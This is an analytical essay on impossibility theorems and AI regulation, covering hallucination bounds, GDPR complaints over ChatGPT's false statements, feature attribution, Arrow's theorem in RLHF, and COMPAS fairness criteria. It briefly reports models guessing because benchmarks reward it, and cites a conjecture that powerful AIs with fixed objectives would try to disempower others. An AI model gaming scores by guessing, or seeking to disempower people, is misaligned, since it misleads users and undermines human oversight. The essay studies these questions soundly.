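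Causal theories don't give car regulators a guarantee either. In the 1990s, airbags killed American children and small adults in low-speed crashes, although the cars met the federal crash standard, which relied on dummies the size of an average man. Regulators added smaller dummies and new tests rather than concluding that crash testing was futile.

Stanovsky and colleagues propose requiring human approval for high-risk uses of deep learning, and clear warnings about possible failures for low-risk ones. Human approval is a sensible precaution where a person can recognise a bad answer. But a regulator has to test the reviewers to find out how often they catch errors, so the proposal still depends on the kind of evidence that Stanovsky and colleagues distrust.

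Martin Wrigley, a British Liberal Democrat MP, made a simpler argument in the House of Commons on 10 December 2025. According to Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate*, he called it a "fundamental problem" that AI is non-deterministic, meaning the same question can get different answers. He said testers therefore could not rely on their usual method of entering known data and checking for the expected result.

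He is right about that method, which suits a payroll program with one correct answer for each employee. But a system can be random and still be testable. A casino can find out whether a die is loaded by rolling it many times, even though nobody can predict the next roll. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one of every hundred answers to a question, an auditor who asks the question 300 times has about a 95 percent chance of seeing that advice at least once. A predictable system can be harder to test, because it may fail only on an input that nobody has tried.

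Wrigley wanted Parliament to regulate how people use AI and what results from it. He compared regulating the technology itself to regulating the wheel instead of the car. His approach may be good policy, but regulators would still have to test the AI systems people use.

### Why language models state falsehoods

Researchers call a language model's plausible but false statements hallucinations. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) claims to prove that nobody can eliminate them. The paper represents the truth as a function *f* that assigns one correct answer to every possible question. Under its definition, a model hallucinates if it gets at least one answer wrong however much training it has had.

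The proof uses diagonalisation, the method behind Turing's argument about the halting problem. It lists every model under consideration at every stage of training, and every possible question. It then defines *f* so that the correct answer to the first question differs from the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second question differs from the second model's answer, and so on, which makes every model on the list wrong about at least one question. A small change to the construction makes each model wrong about infinitely many.

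The theorem thus shows that for any model there is some possible "truth" that it gets wrong, because somebody can define the truth by contradicting the model. It does not follow that truths in the actual world are defined this way. The boiling point of water, for example, doesn't depend on what a chatbot says about it. Xu and colleagues reason that the result carries over because their formal world is part of the real one, but they would need to show that the questions people ask include the ones in the construction. Their definition of hallucination is also unusually strict. Each question has exactly one correct answer, so a model that replies "I don't know" is hallucinating, and so is a printed encyclopedia, because it leaves some questions unanswered.

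*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) accepts the theorem but argues that a model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still rarely give a wrong answer. Suppose people ask the first question on an infinite list half of the time, the second a quarter of the time, the third an eighth of the time, and so on. If a model got the first thirty questions right and every later one wrong, fewer than one in a billion of its answers would be wrong.

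*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) sensibly concludes from Xu and colleagues' theorem that developers should aim to reduce and manage errors. It also infers that models need outside help, such as a searchable database. Databases do help, but that doesn't follow from the theorem. A model with a fixed database is still a single computable system, so the construction used in the proof applies to it too.

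Kalai and Vempala's theorem, from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), is much more informative because it gives a rate. It concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that nobody can work out from other facts. Suppose a model's training data contains a million statements of people's birthdays, and 200,000 of them occur only once. By the Good-Turing estimate, the next such statement has about a 20 percent chance of being absent from the data. A calibrated model reproduces the statistics of its training data, so about 20 percent of the birthdays it states will also be new. It has no information about those dates and will get only about one in 365 right, so almost 20 percent of its statements about birthdays will be false.

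Kalai and Vempala also show that the minimum rate cannot be much higher in general, by constructing a calibrated method that makes errors at only about this rate. The result assumes that false statements far outnumber true ones. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of the bound no longer sets any minimum once the training set is large enough compared with the number of statements the model has not seen. The result does not cover facts that appear thousands of times in the training data, such as the capital of France.

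A model can also avoid these errors by giving up calibration. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues describe a system that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it has limited use. They argue that useful models guess partly because the usual tests reward guessing. A correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, so a guess can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

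"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model that a correct answer earns one point, declining to answer earns zero, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the confidence it should have before answering. If *t* is 90 percent, a mistake loses nine points. A model that is 80 percent sure would lose a point on average by answering, so it does better to decline. A regulator who sets an accuracy benchmark could adopt this rule. Without it, the benchmark could encourage the guesses it was supposed to reduce.

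### Inevitable errors and the duty of accuracy

If language models will always make some errors, a developer might argue that the law cannot require them to be accurate. Two complaints by noyb, a privacy organisation based in Vienna, test this argument. In April 2024, noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT had repeatedly given a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and that it could block answers to certain questions only by also blocking other information about the same person.

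The second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned a far more harmful error. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year prison sentence. This was false, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children.

The General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, requires personal data to be accurate and whoever processes them to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Xu and colleagues' theorem does not make this duty impossible to meet. It guarantees that a model will get some question wrong under some possible set of facts, whereas Holmen's complaint concerned one statement about one man. Kalai and Vempala's result puts a bound on the average error rate over many statements, and a model with a high average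 can still produce no false statements about Holmen. Later versions of ChatGPT searched the web when asked about a person, and noyb reported that the murder story no longer appeared, but still objected that the false data might remain inside the model.

A company would have a better argument if the law required correct answers about everybody before anyone complained. Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated model that answers every question about obscure people will get many of them wrong, but the model doesn't have to answer. OpenAI objects that blocking would remove true information as well as false. That is a drawback of declining to answer, and a court can weigh it against the harm to the person concerned.

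Even a real impossibility would not necessarily excuse a company. In a May 2024 report on ChatGPT, a task force of European data protection authorities said that companies could not use technical impossibility to justify breaking data protection rules. A lawyer at noyb argued that if a system cannot produce accurate results about individuals, nobody may use it to generate data about them. On that view, a proof that errors are inevitable would be a reason to prohibit some uses of the system. The proof does not settle whether to exempt developers or ban their products, because that depends on how much error the law tolerates.

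The Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises OpenAI in Europe, received the Austrian complaint in September 2024. When noyb filed the Norwegian one six months later, the commission told the news site TechCrunch that it was still handling the first. No authority had ruled on either complaint by then.

### Explaining a decision

Laws sometimes also require a company to explain what its system decided. Many companies use feature attribution, which assigns each piece of information about a person a number for its contribution to the result. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the person's score and a baseline score. It is linear if the contributions for two models added together are the sums of the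 contributions for each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most popular methods, have both properties.

The theorem states that if the models considered are flexible enough, conclusions drawn from these numbers about how a model responds to small changes may be no better than random guesses. In the worst case, a rule that identifies 80 percent of the features that matter locally will also pick out at least 80 percent of those that do not.

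A credit score based only on income shows why. Suppose the baseline applicant earns €20,000 and scores 30, while Anna earns €40,000 and scores 50. Any complete method must attribute +20 to Anna's income, because income is the only input. But Anna wants to know whether earning €42,000 would get her the loan. At that income her score might rise, stay the same or fall, and the attribution is +20 in all three cases.

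The lender can find out by running the model again with an income of €42,000. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what the person needs to know and then querying the model directly. This takes more work when many features could change at once, but the theorem doesn't apply because the method doesn't rely on attributions. The theorem is also a worst-case result. For a simple model in which each extra euro always adds the same amount to the score, the attributions would have given Anna the right answer.

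European law already leaves room for the better method. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company might meet this duty by telling people how far different personal data would have changed the result.

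American lenders must instead give the specific principal reasons for refusing credit. Attributions may suit that duty better because they account for the gap between an applicant's score and the baseline, but they are misleading if the lender presents them as advice on what to change. Before approving an explanation method, a regulator should therefore decide whether applicants are owed an explanation of the past decision or a way to get a different one.

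## Arrow's theorem and whose values AI should follow

An auditor can test whether a chatbot behaves as it should only if someone has decided how it should behave. Companies settle much of this by asking people to compare pairs of answers and training the model towards the answers people prefer. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as the leading companies' main strategy. If people disagree, the training has to combine their judgements, a step that *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likens to "a hidden ballot box". Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how groups can combine their members' preferences. Some writers on AI cite its best-known result, Arrow's theorem, as proof that no AI can follow everybody's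 values.

### A majority that goes round in circles

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether their country should legalise assisted dying. The chatbot could give an opinion (A), set out both sides (B) or decline to answer (C). Three groups of people, equal in size, rank these answers differently.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
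| 3 | C | A | B |

The third group wants the chatbot to stay out of the matter, but would rather hear an open opinion than what it considers a pretence of neutrality. Each ranking makes sense on its own, yet groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Whichever answer the chatbot gives, two thirds of the people would prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

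In RLHF, a developer usually fits a reward model, which gives each answer *x* a score *r*(*x*). Under the standard version, the Bradley–Terry model, a person prefers *x* to *y* with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*))</sup>). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof that, with unlimited data and unrestricted scores, this model ranks answers by their Borda score. An answer's Borda score is the average share of people who prefer it to another answer drawn at random from the sample.

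In the cycle, two thirds of people prefer A to B and one third prefer A to C, so A's Borda score is one half. B and C also score one half, so the reward model gives all three answers the same score. It predicts an even split on every pair, although the real split is always two to one. It would give the same scores if everybody were indifferent, so anyone who looks only at the scores will miss the conflict.

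In the ideal case, the next stage of training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that depends only on its score. Equal scores therefore leave the relative probabilities of the three answers unchanged. If the chatbot always gave one of these three answers and declined 80 percent of the time before this stage, it would still decline 80 percent of the time afterward.

A near-duplicate answer can break this tie. Suppose the sample contains two nearly identical versions of B. The Borda scores are then about 56 percent for A, 50 percent for each version of B and 44 percent for C, so training now favours giving an opinion, although nobody's preferences have changed. Language models easily produce such near-duplicates because they can phrase one answer in many ways, as Halpern and colleagues explain. They describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close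 neighbours, but the developer has to decide what counts as close.

### What Arrow proved

Arrow asked whether any rule could avoid such trouble. Suppose a finite number of people each rank at least three options, and write *x* ≻<sub>*i*</sub> *y* if person *i* prefers *x* to *y*. A rule *F* turns these individual rankings into a group ranking, in which *x* ≻ *y* means that *x* is above *y*, and *x* ≿ *y* means that *x* is above or tied with *y*. Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all of the following five conditions.

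| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works whatever rankings people have | *F*(≻<sub>1</sub>, …, ≻<sub>*n*</sub>) exists for every combination of rankings |
| Ordered result | The group ranking covers every pair and contains no cycles | *x* ≿ *y* or *y* ≿ *x*; if *x* ≿ *y* and *y* ≿ *z*, then *x* ≿ *z* |
| Pareto condition | A unanimous preference prevails | If *x* ≻<sub>*i*</sub> *y* for every *i*, then *x* ≻ *y* |
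| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's order of two options depends only on how each person orders those two | If every *i* orders *x* and *y* the same way in two cases, so does the group |
| No dictator | Nobody's preferences always prevail | No *i* exists such that *x* ≻<sub>*i*</sub> *y* always implies *x* ≻ *y* |

Majority voting on each pair meets every condition except the second, which the cycle violates. The proof that no other rule meets them all also relies on the cycle.

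A group of people wins *x* against *y* if the rule puts *x* above *y* when all its members prefer *x* and everybody else prefers *y*. A group that wins one pair controls every pair, meaning that the rule follows its members' shared preference whatever anyone else prefers. Suppose the members rank *x* first, *y* second and *z* third, while everybody else puts *y* first and orders *x* and *z* as they like. The rule puts *x* above *y* because the group wins that pair, and *y* above *z* because everyone prefers *y* to *z*, so it must put *x* above *z*. Independence means that only people's orderings of *x* and *z* can affect this result, and the outsiders were free to order them either way. The group therefore controls *x* against *z*, and similar steps extend its control to all other pairs.

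By the Pareto condition, the whole population controls every pair. But any controlling group of two or more people contains a smaller controlling group. Suppose we divide the group into two parts. The first part has the ranking of group 1 in the table above, the second has that of group 2, and everybody else has that of group 3. Both parts prefer B to C, so the rule puts B above C. If it also puts A above C, the first part has got its way against everybody else, because nobody else prefers A to C. If it doesn't, C is at least level with A, so B is above A, and the second part has got its way, because nobody else prefers B to A. Either way, a smaller group controls every pair. Repeating the division eventually leaves one person, a dictator, in control.

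Most practical rules avoid Arrow's impossibility result by giving up independence, and Conitzer and colleagues regard this as the theorem's general lesson for rules that use only rankings. But there are many ways to give it up. In their example, 23 people rank three options: four choose the order ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA.

| Rule | How it works | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Each ranking gives two points to its first option and one to its second | C, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20 |
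| Instant run-off | The option with the fewest first places drops out, and its supporters' next choices count instead | A, by 12 votes to B's 11 |
| Ranked pairs | The narrowest majority in the cycle, 12 to 11 for A over B, does not count | B |

The Borda count puts C above B here, but if A drops out, B beats C by 13 votes to 10, even though no voter has changed their ranking of B and C.

### Strategic voting

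Arrow's theorem takes people's rankings as given, but people may not report their rankings honestly. Suppose a rule always picks a single winner, people may have any ranking, and at least three options can win. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that the rule either is a dictatorship or sometimes gives somebody a reason to misreport.

In the example of 23 people, nine rank the options BCA, and their last choice, A, wins the instant run-off. If two of the nine pretend to prefer C to B, B has only seven first places and drops out. C then beats A by 15 votes to 8, and all nine get their second choice.

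Evaluators can also gain by exaggerating their ratings. Conitzer and colleagues imagine an evaluator who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10, while two others give it 6. An honest report makes the average 5, but a report of 0 lowers it to 4, closer to what the evaluator wants. The median stays at 6 either way. With the median, no evaluator can gain by misreporting, as long as each only wants the result to be close to their own rating. This doesn't contradict Gibbard and Satterthwaite, because it restricts the preferences people may have.

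Paid evaluators may have little reason to lie about their preferences, but political campaigners would have good reason to if a company let the public vote on how its chatbot treats their cause. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies alignment methods that never reward lying. Its key example is random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows their preferences. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's report matters only if they are picked, and it is then followed. The drawback is that extreme preferences are sometimes followed too, so if one person in a thousand wants the chatbot to help poisoners, it will help them one time in a thousand.

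### Does the theorem rule out alignment with everyone?

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) concludes that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible". His argument from Arrow's theorem assumes that a democratic way of combining evaluators' rankings must meet Arrow's conditions. This is doubtful for independence, which ordinary elections violate whenever a minor candidate splits a major candidate's vote. Standard reward models also violate independence, as the two versions of B showed, so the theorem doesn't imply that one evaluator dictates the result.

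Mishra's list of conditions also omits unrestricted domain, and the theorem is false without it. He infers from the theorem that there is no "unique" voting rule for training AI, but it shows only that no rule meets every condition, not that several rules are equally good. The example of 23 people supports his point better, because three reasonable rules produce three different winners.

He also relies on a theorem that the economist Amartya Sen published in 1970. It states that no rule can work for all preferences, respect unanimity and give at least two people the final say over some private matter each. Sen's example involves two people, Prude and Lewd, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.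 If each has the final say over his own reading, nobody reading it ranks above Prude reading it, and Lewd reading it ranks above nobody reading it. But both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so respecting unanimity completes a cycle.

Mishra's own version does not produce this conflict. One evaluator ranks a chatbot's possible answers about a political party from best to worst as neutral, "fascist", "not fascist". The other ranks them "not fascist", neutral, "fascist". Answering "not fascist" respects the rights Mishra gives both evaluators, and there is no other answer that both prefer.

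Sen's theorem is still correct, but it depends on people caring about what others read. A chatbot that talks to Prude and Lewd separately can let each choose for himself, though both will like the outcome less than if Prude had read the book. Many people would accept that. Mishra goes further and says that any AI built with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect. The theorems show only that some combinations of preferences cause conflict, so a particular user may still get everything she wants.

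Developers also never see everybody's preferences. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) studies rules that work from a random sample of people and issues. If every issue has two possible outcomes and the sample is large enough, the policy that agrees with the most sampled votes will agree with the whole population nearly as much as any policy could. With three or more outcomes, a version of Arrow's theorem applies. No such rule can respect unanimity and independence and also settle on an answer, as the sample grows, in every case where the population is not evenly split.

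Qiu treats RLHF as a case with two outcomes because evaluators compare two answers at a time. This is only partly reassuring, since in the assisted dying cycle even the best ranking agrees with only five of the nine judgements (one for each group and pair). A larger sample would give a more precise estimate of that disagreement but would not reduce it. Qiu concludes, more moderately than Mishra, that developers face trade-offs and should manage them explicitly.

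### Ways out and what they cost

One way to try to avoid Arrow's theorem is to ask how strongly people feel. Suppose group 1 gives A, B and C ratings of 10, 8 and 0, group 2 gives them 0, 10 and 5, and group 3 gives them 5, 0 and 10. The totals are 15, 18 and 15, so B wins. If group 3 doubles all its ratings, the totals become 20, 18 and 25, and C wins. We therefore need to know whether group 3 cares twice as much or just uses bigger numbers. Sen showed that ratings avoid Arrow's theorem only if they are comparable between people, and no measuring instrument can tell us whether they are.

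RLHF usually collects too little information to measure how strongly people hold their preferences. Halpern and colleagues point out that one comparison per person cannot distinguish a population that hardly cares from one split into two equal camps that care intensely. Under some assumptions about the structure of preferences, two comparisons per person are enough to work out which kinds of voters there are and in what proportions. The time people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

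Arrow's theorem may also not apply if people's preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options can be placed on a line so that each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite on either side. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting then produces no cycles when the number of voters is odd, and the median voter's favourite wins. If group 3 ranked the answers about assisted dying as C, B, A, all three groups would fit the line from giving an opinion to declining, and setting out both sides would win. With three options on a line, nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle one last. In the original rankings each option is some group's last choice, so they fit no line. A developer can check whether people's preferences are single-peaked but can't make them so.

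Another option is to choose an answer at random. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities for the answers that no other answer or lottery beats on average. In the cycle, it gives each answer a probability of one third, and if one answer beats every other, it always chooses that one. A newer training method, Nash learning from human feedback, aims for such a lottery by making the model compete against versions of itself. This keeps the disagreement visible, whereas the reward model leaves the original balance between the answers unchanged. However, users who ask the same question will get different treatment, which is easier to defend for a question about assisted dying than for a decision about who gets medical advice.

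Finally, different people can use different AI systems. Mishra recommends this, and Conitzer and colleagues compare it to friends who can't agree on a restaurant and so eat in separate groups. But Conitzer and colleagues warn that it can divide people unnecessarily, that a national government may need one system for everyone, and that AIs with competing goals may come into conflict. Members of each community will still disagree with one another. Separate systems also don't protect people outside the conversation, such as the victims of a chatbot willing to help its users commit fraud.

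### Better rules for training

Conitzer and colleagues want developers to make explicit how they combine people's preferences. In one of their proposals, several people rank the same answers, a stated voting rule combines the rankings, and the reward model learns from the result. They also consider written principles, as in constitutional AI, where a model judges answers by a list of rules. If the principles lead to different rankings, they can be treated as voters, and Arrow's theorem can apply to them too. But a dictator may be harmless when the voters are principles, because giving "do not help build weapons" absolute priority over "be concise" does not deny any person a say.

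Current methods have some failures that Arrow's theorem does not make inevitable. Real reward models can't give each answer an independent score, because they have to generalise to answers nobody has rated. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies a simple case in which the score is a weighted sum of an answer's features. It proves that standard ways of fitting the weights can violate the Pareto condition, so the model may score one answer above another that every evaluator prefers. This can happen because the same weights apply to every comparison, and the weights that fit best overall may contradict a unanimous judgement.

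This is a worst-case result, and Ge and colleagues offer a remedy. Their rule ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, while respecting unanimous preferences and the limits of the model, so it always satisfies the Pareto condition. It also adopts the majority's ranking whenever majority preferences form one that the model can represent. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes a practical algorithm that violates the two conditions less often than the standard method and can handle data with cycles.

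### Fixed objectives and future people

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that high-stakes AI systems should not have objectives that rank every possible outcome. He largely sets Arrow's theorem aside, saying that its constraints "may not apply to AI systems". He mentions two: that people's preferences are not comparable, and that people must have no reason to lie. The second belongs to Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem, not Arrow's.

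His argument relies on population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. One of the theorems he uses is by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. To illustrate it, let 100 be a very high level of welfare, and let 1, 2 and 3 be levels at which life is barely worth living.

| Population | Comparison | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| W: a million people at 100 | | |
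| X: the same million at 101, plus a vast number of others at 1 | X is at least as good as W | Making people happier and adding lives worth living does no harm |
| Y: as many people as in X, all at 2 | Y is at least as good as X | Equality can outweigh the loss to the happiest if enough others gain |
| Z: as many people as in Y, all at 3 | Z is better than Y | Everybody is better off and equally so |
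| W again | W is at least as good as Z | Some very happy population is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living |

Together, the four comparisons imply that W is better than itself, so no consistent ranking satisfies all four principles. Eckersley adds that philosophers and voters don't agree on which principle to reject, and that building one answer into a machine would be irresponsible. He therefore wants the machine to be uncertain. It could leave some outcomes unranked, or assign probabilities to different rankings.

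He proves that uncertainty has a minimum. If *n* principles form such a cycle, the machine must give at least one of them a probability of 1/*n* or more of being violated. Every ranking violates at least one of these principles, so the probabilities must add up to at least 1. With four principles, at least one has a 25 percent or greater chance of being violated.

A fixed objective that rejects one of the principles is consistent with the theorem. Eckersley's case against such an objective rests on a value premise. To apply the theorem to AI, he also needs the premise that real systems compare populations of different sizes. He argues that a system allocating medical care does this indirectly, because it affects fertility as well as length of life. That is reasonable, but many AI systems never make such choices. A machine with uncertain objectives still has to act, and he admits that none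 of its options is ideal, including doing nothing, choosing at random and asking a person. His proposal is most useful for deciding when a system should refer a decision to a human. He also conjectures that powerful AIs with no uncertainty in their objectives will try to disempower others.

### Changing values and fair procedures

Großmann cites Eckersley and Ge and colleagues to support a broader claim, that human values provide no single, fixed target for alignment, and concludes that alignment is not well defined. His separate claim that alignment is unsolvable assumes that somebody has already specified a target. Even removing bias from a language model involves contested choices. One early method deleted the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female", so somebody had to decide which was a stereotype.

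Arrow's theorem takes preferences as fixed, whereas Großmann stresses that they change. Many people now reject views on gender and sexuality that were widespread decades ago. AI may itself change preferences, for example by making people more willing to let machines act for them. A company could then meet its target partly by shifting what people want. Changing preferences are a serious problem for one-off certification, but no impossibility theorem establishes that preferences change. That is a claim about society, which researchers can test with surveys.

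He also argues that aligned systems would not be enough for safety, because harm can arise from how they interact. In one experiment he reports, organisations of several AI agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria.

The philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling accept that people's values differ, and propose aligning AI with principles that come from a fair process instead of searching for one correct set of values. Großmann finds this more plausible, but replies that the problem then becomes how to define a fair process.

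He is right that the problem moves, but it may become easier. People who will never agree about assisted dying often accept the same parliament and courts. A process can also include discussion, which may change people's preferences before they vote. The proposal is weakest where people disagree about who should take part, as with a chatbot whose users live in a hundred countries and have no parliament that they all recognise.

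### An older dispute about democracy

Political scientists argued about Arrow's theorem long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), William Riker used it to attack the idea that elections reveal a popular will. Different voting rules can produce different winners from the same preferences, and when majority preferences form a cycle, whoever controls the agenda can decide the result. Riker concluded that voters' only meaningful power is to remove officials they dislike. He supported this with historical cases, including the 1860 presidential election, which Abraham Lincoln won with about 40 percent of the vote. Riker believed that voters' preferences among the candidates had formed a cycle.

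Gerry Mackie re-examined these cases in *Democracy Defended* (2003). Ballots in 1860 didn't record second choices, so Riker had to estimate them, and Mackie found that better estimates gave no cycle. He reached similar conclusions about almost all the other published examples and argued that harmful cycles are rare in real politics. Arrow's theorem guarantees that every rule fails for some set of preferences, but how often such preferences occur is an empirical question.

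Arguments about AI need the same evidence. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if at least three people each rank the answers uniformly at random, cycles become almost certain as the number of answers grows. With three people and three answers, the chance of a cycle is only 12 in 216, or about 6 percent. But people don't rank answers at random, and the paper calls the assumption of uniform randomness "sometimes too restrictive". It resembles the uniform averaging behind the no-free-lunch theorems.

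Cycles appear more readily when the voters are measurements. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated metrics such as accuracy and running time as voters ranking language models, and found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of a well-known benchmark. The search covered many combinations of metrics and models, so finding one cycle per subject is an easy standard to meet. Still, a regulator who combines several benchmarks into one ranking should expect the order to depend on how they are combined.

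The choice of rule still matters despite Mackie's evidence, because rules can disagree even without a cycle. Conitzer and colleagues describe a group in which 52 percent prefer a Chinese restaurant and 48 percent an Indian one. When the Chinese restaurant's two floors are listed as separate options, its supporters split evenly between them. The Indian restaurant then wins with 48 percent of first choices, although a majority prefers each floor to the Indian restaurant.

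### What a regulator can ask

No AI could obey a law that required it to satisfy Arrow's five conditions for every possible set of preferences. But no government imposes that requirement on its own elections, to which the theorem also applies. Arrow's theorem is therefore no special reason to ban AI, nor is it an excuse for developers to ignore people's preferences.

A developer that combines people's rankings has to give up at least one of Arrow's conditions, and a regulator can ask which one and why. Mishra suggests publishing the voting rule in the model card, the document that describes a model to its users. For a standard reward model, the developer would have to say that how two answers rank against each other depends on which other answers were in the sample, and explain how it chose the sample. A developer that uses the strength of people's preferences should explain how it compares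 strength between people, and one that builds separate systems for different communities should say who decides which community a user belongs to.

Some of these statements are easy to check. An auditor can look for pairs of answers on which all evaluators agreed and see whether the reward model ranks them the same way. To look for cycles, the developer would have to ask the same panel to compare every pair among a few answers. This costs more than collecting one judgement per pair but is feasible for a few hundred contested questions. Until the developer publishes its rule for combining judgements, the people who supply them and the people who use the chatbot can't read the rule or campaign to change it, as voters can with the rules of an election.

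## Fairness criteria that cannot all be met

People who agree that an AI system should treat two groups equally can still mean incompatible things by it. The best-known example is the dispute over COMPAS, a program that many American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica accused it of bias against Black defendants, citing the analysis in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. COMPAS's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high score indicated the same likelihood of reoffending for defendants of both races. Both sides' figures were correct, but researchers then proved that no imperfect tool could have met both standards, because the two groups reoffended at different rates.

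### The COMPAS figures

ProPublica's reporters obtained the 2013 and 2014 scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and matched them with later arrest records. They treated scores of 1 to 4 out of 10 as low and higher scores as high. They counted people as reoffenders if police booked them into jail for a new offence within two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
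| Reoffended, high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, high score | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on two error rates. The false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders who got a high score, was 45 percent for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23 percent for white defendants. The false negative rate, the share of reoffenders who got a low score, was 28 percent for Black defendants and 48 percent for white defendants.

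Northpointe preferred precision, the share of high-scoring defendants who reoffended. It was close to equal, at 63 percent for Black defendants and 59 percent for white defendants. A defendant who will never reoffend has reason to care about the false positive rate, while a judge interpreting a high score needs to know its precision.

The base rate, the share of each group that reoffended, was 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white ones. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in assembling the data behind these figures had raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The mistake also distorted precision but hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates. The records also show arrests rather than crimes, so heavier policing of one group would raise its recorded base rate.

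### Chouldechova's identity

The statistician Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides' figures had to conflict. Suppose a share *p* of a group of *N* people will reoffend. A tool with a false negative rate of FNR gives high scores to (1 − FNR) × *pN* of them. If its precision is PPV (for "positive predictive value"), then for every correct high score there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones. Dividing the mistaken high scores by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

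FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. For example, suppose a tool that predicts reoffending has a precision of 80 percent and a false negative rate of 20 percent in two groups of 100 people. In the first group, 50 people will reoffend. The tool gives high scores to 40 of them and to 10 of the 50 who will not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 20 percent. In the second group, only 20 people will reoffend. The tool gives high scores to 16 of them and to 4 of the 80 who will not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 5 percent.

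Northpointe called the unequal error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups with different distributions of scores. This answer is incomplete, because the identity requires a difference but doesn't determine its size. With the base rates in Broward County, a tool with a precision of 90 percent and a false negative rate of 10 percent in both groups would have false positive rates of about 11 and 6 percent, a difference of about 4 percentage points before rounding. The difference for COMPAS was 21 points. Predicting arrests as accurately as this hypothetical tool may be impossible, but the theorem doesn't show that it is.

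### Scores that state a probability

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a label. They consider three conditions:

1. The scores are calibrated in each group, so that of the people in either group with a score of 0.3, for example, 30 percent reoffend.
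2. People who will reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
3. People who will not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

Their theorem is that a tool can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly.

This follows from a few lines of algebra. If scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate, *p*. Let *x* be the average score of people who will reoffend and *y* the average score of those who won't, and suppose that *x* and *y* are the same in both groups. Then *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, which rearranges to *p*/(1 − *p*) = *y*/(1 − *x*). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so the base rates must be the same too. For example, if *x* is 0.7 and *y* is 0.3, the base rate must be one half. The only exception is when *x* is 1, in which case *y* must be 0 and the tool is never wrong.

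Neither exception helps a court much. When base rates are equal, a tool can meet all three conditions by giving everyone the same score, but the judge then learns nothing about any particular defendant. Meeting the conditions therefore doesn't show that a tool is useful.

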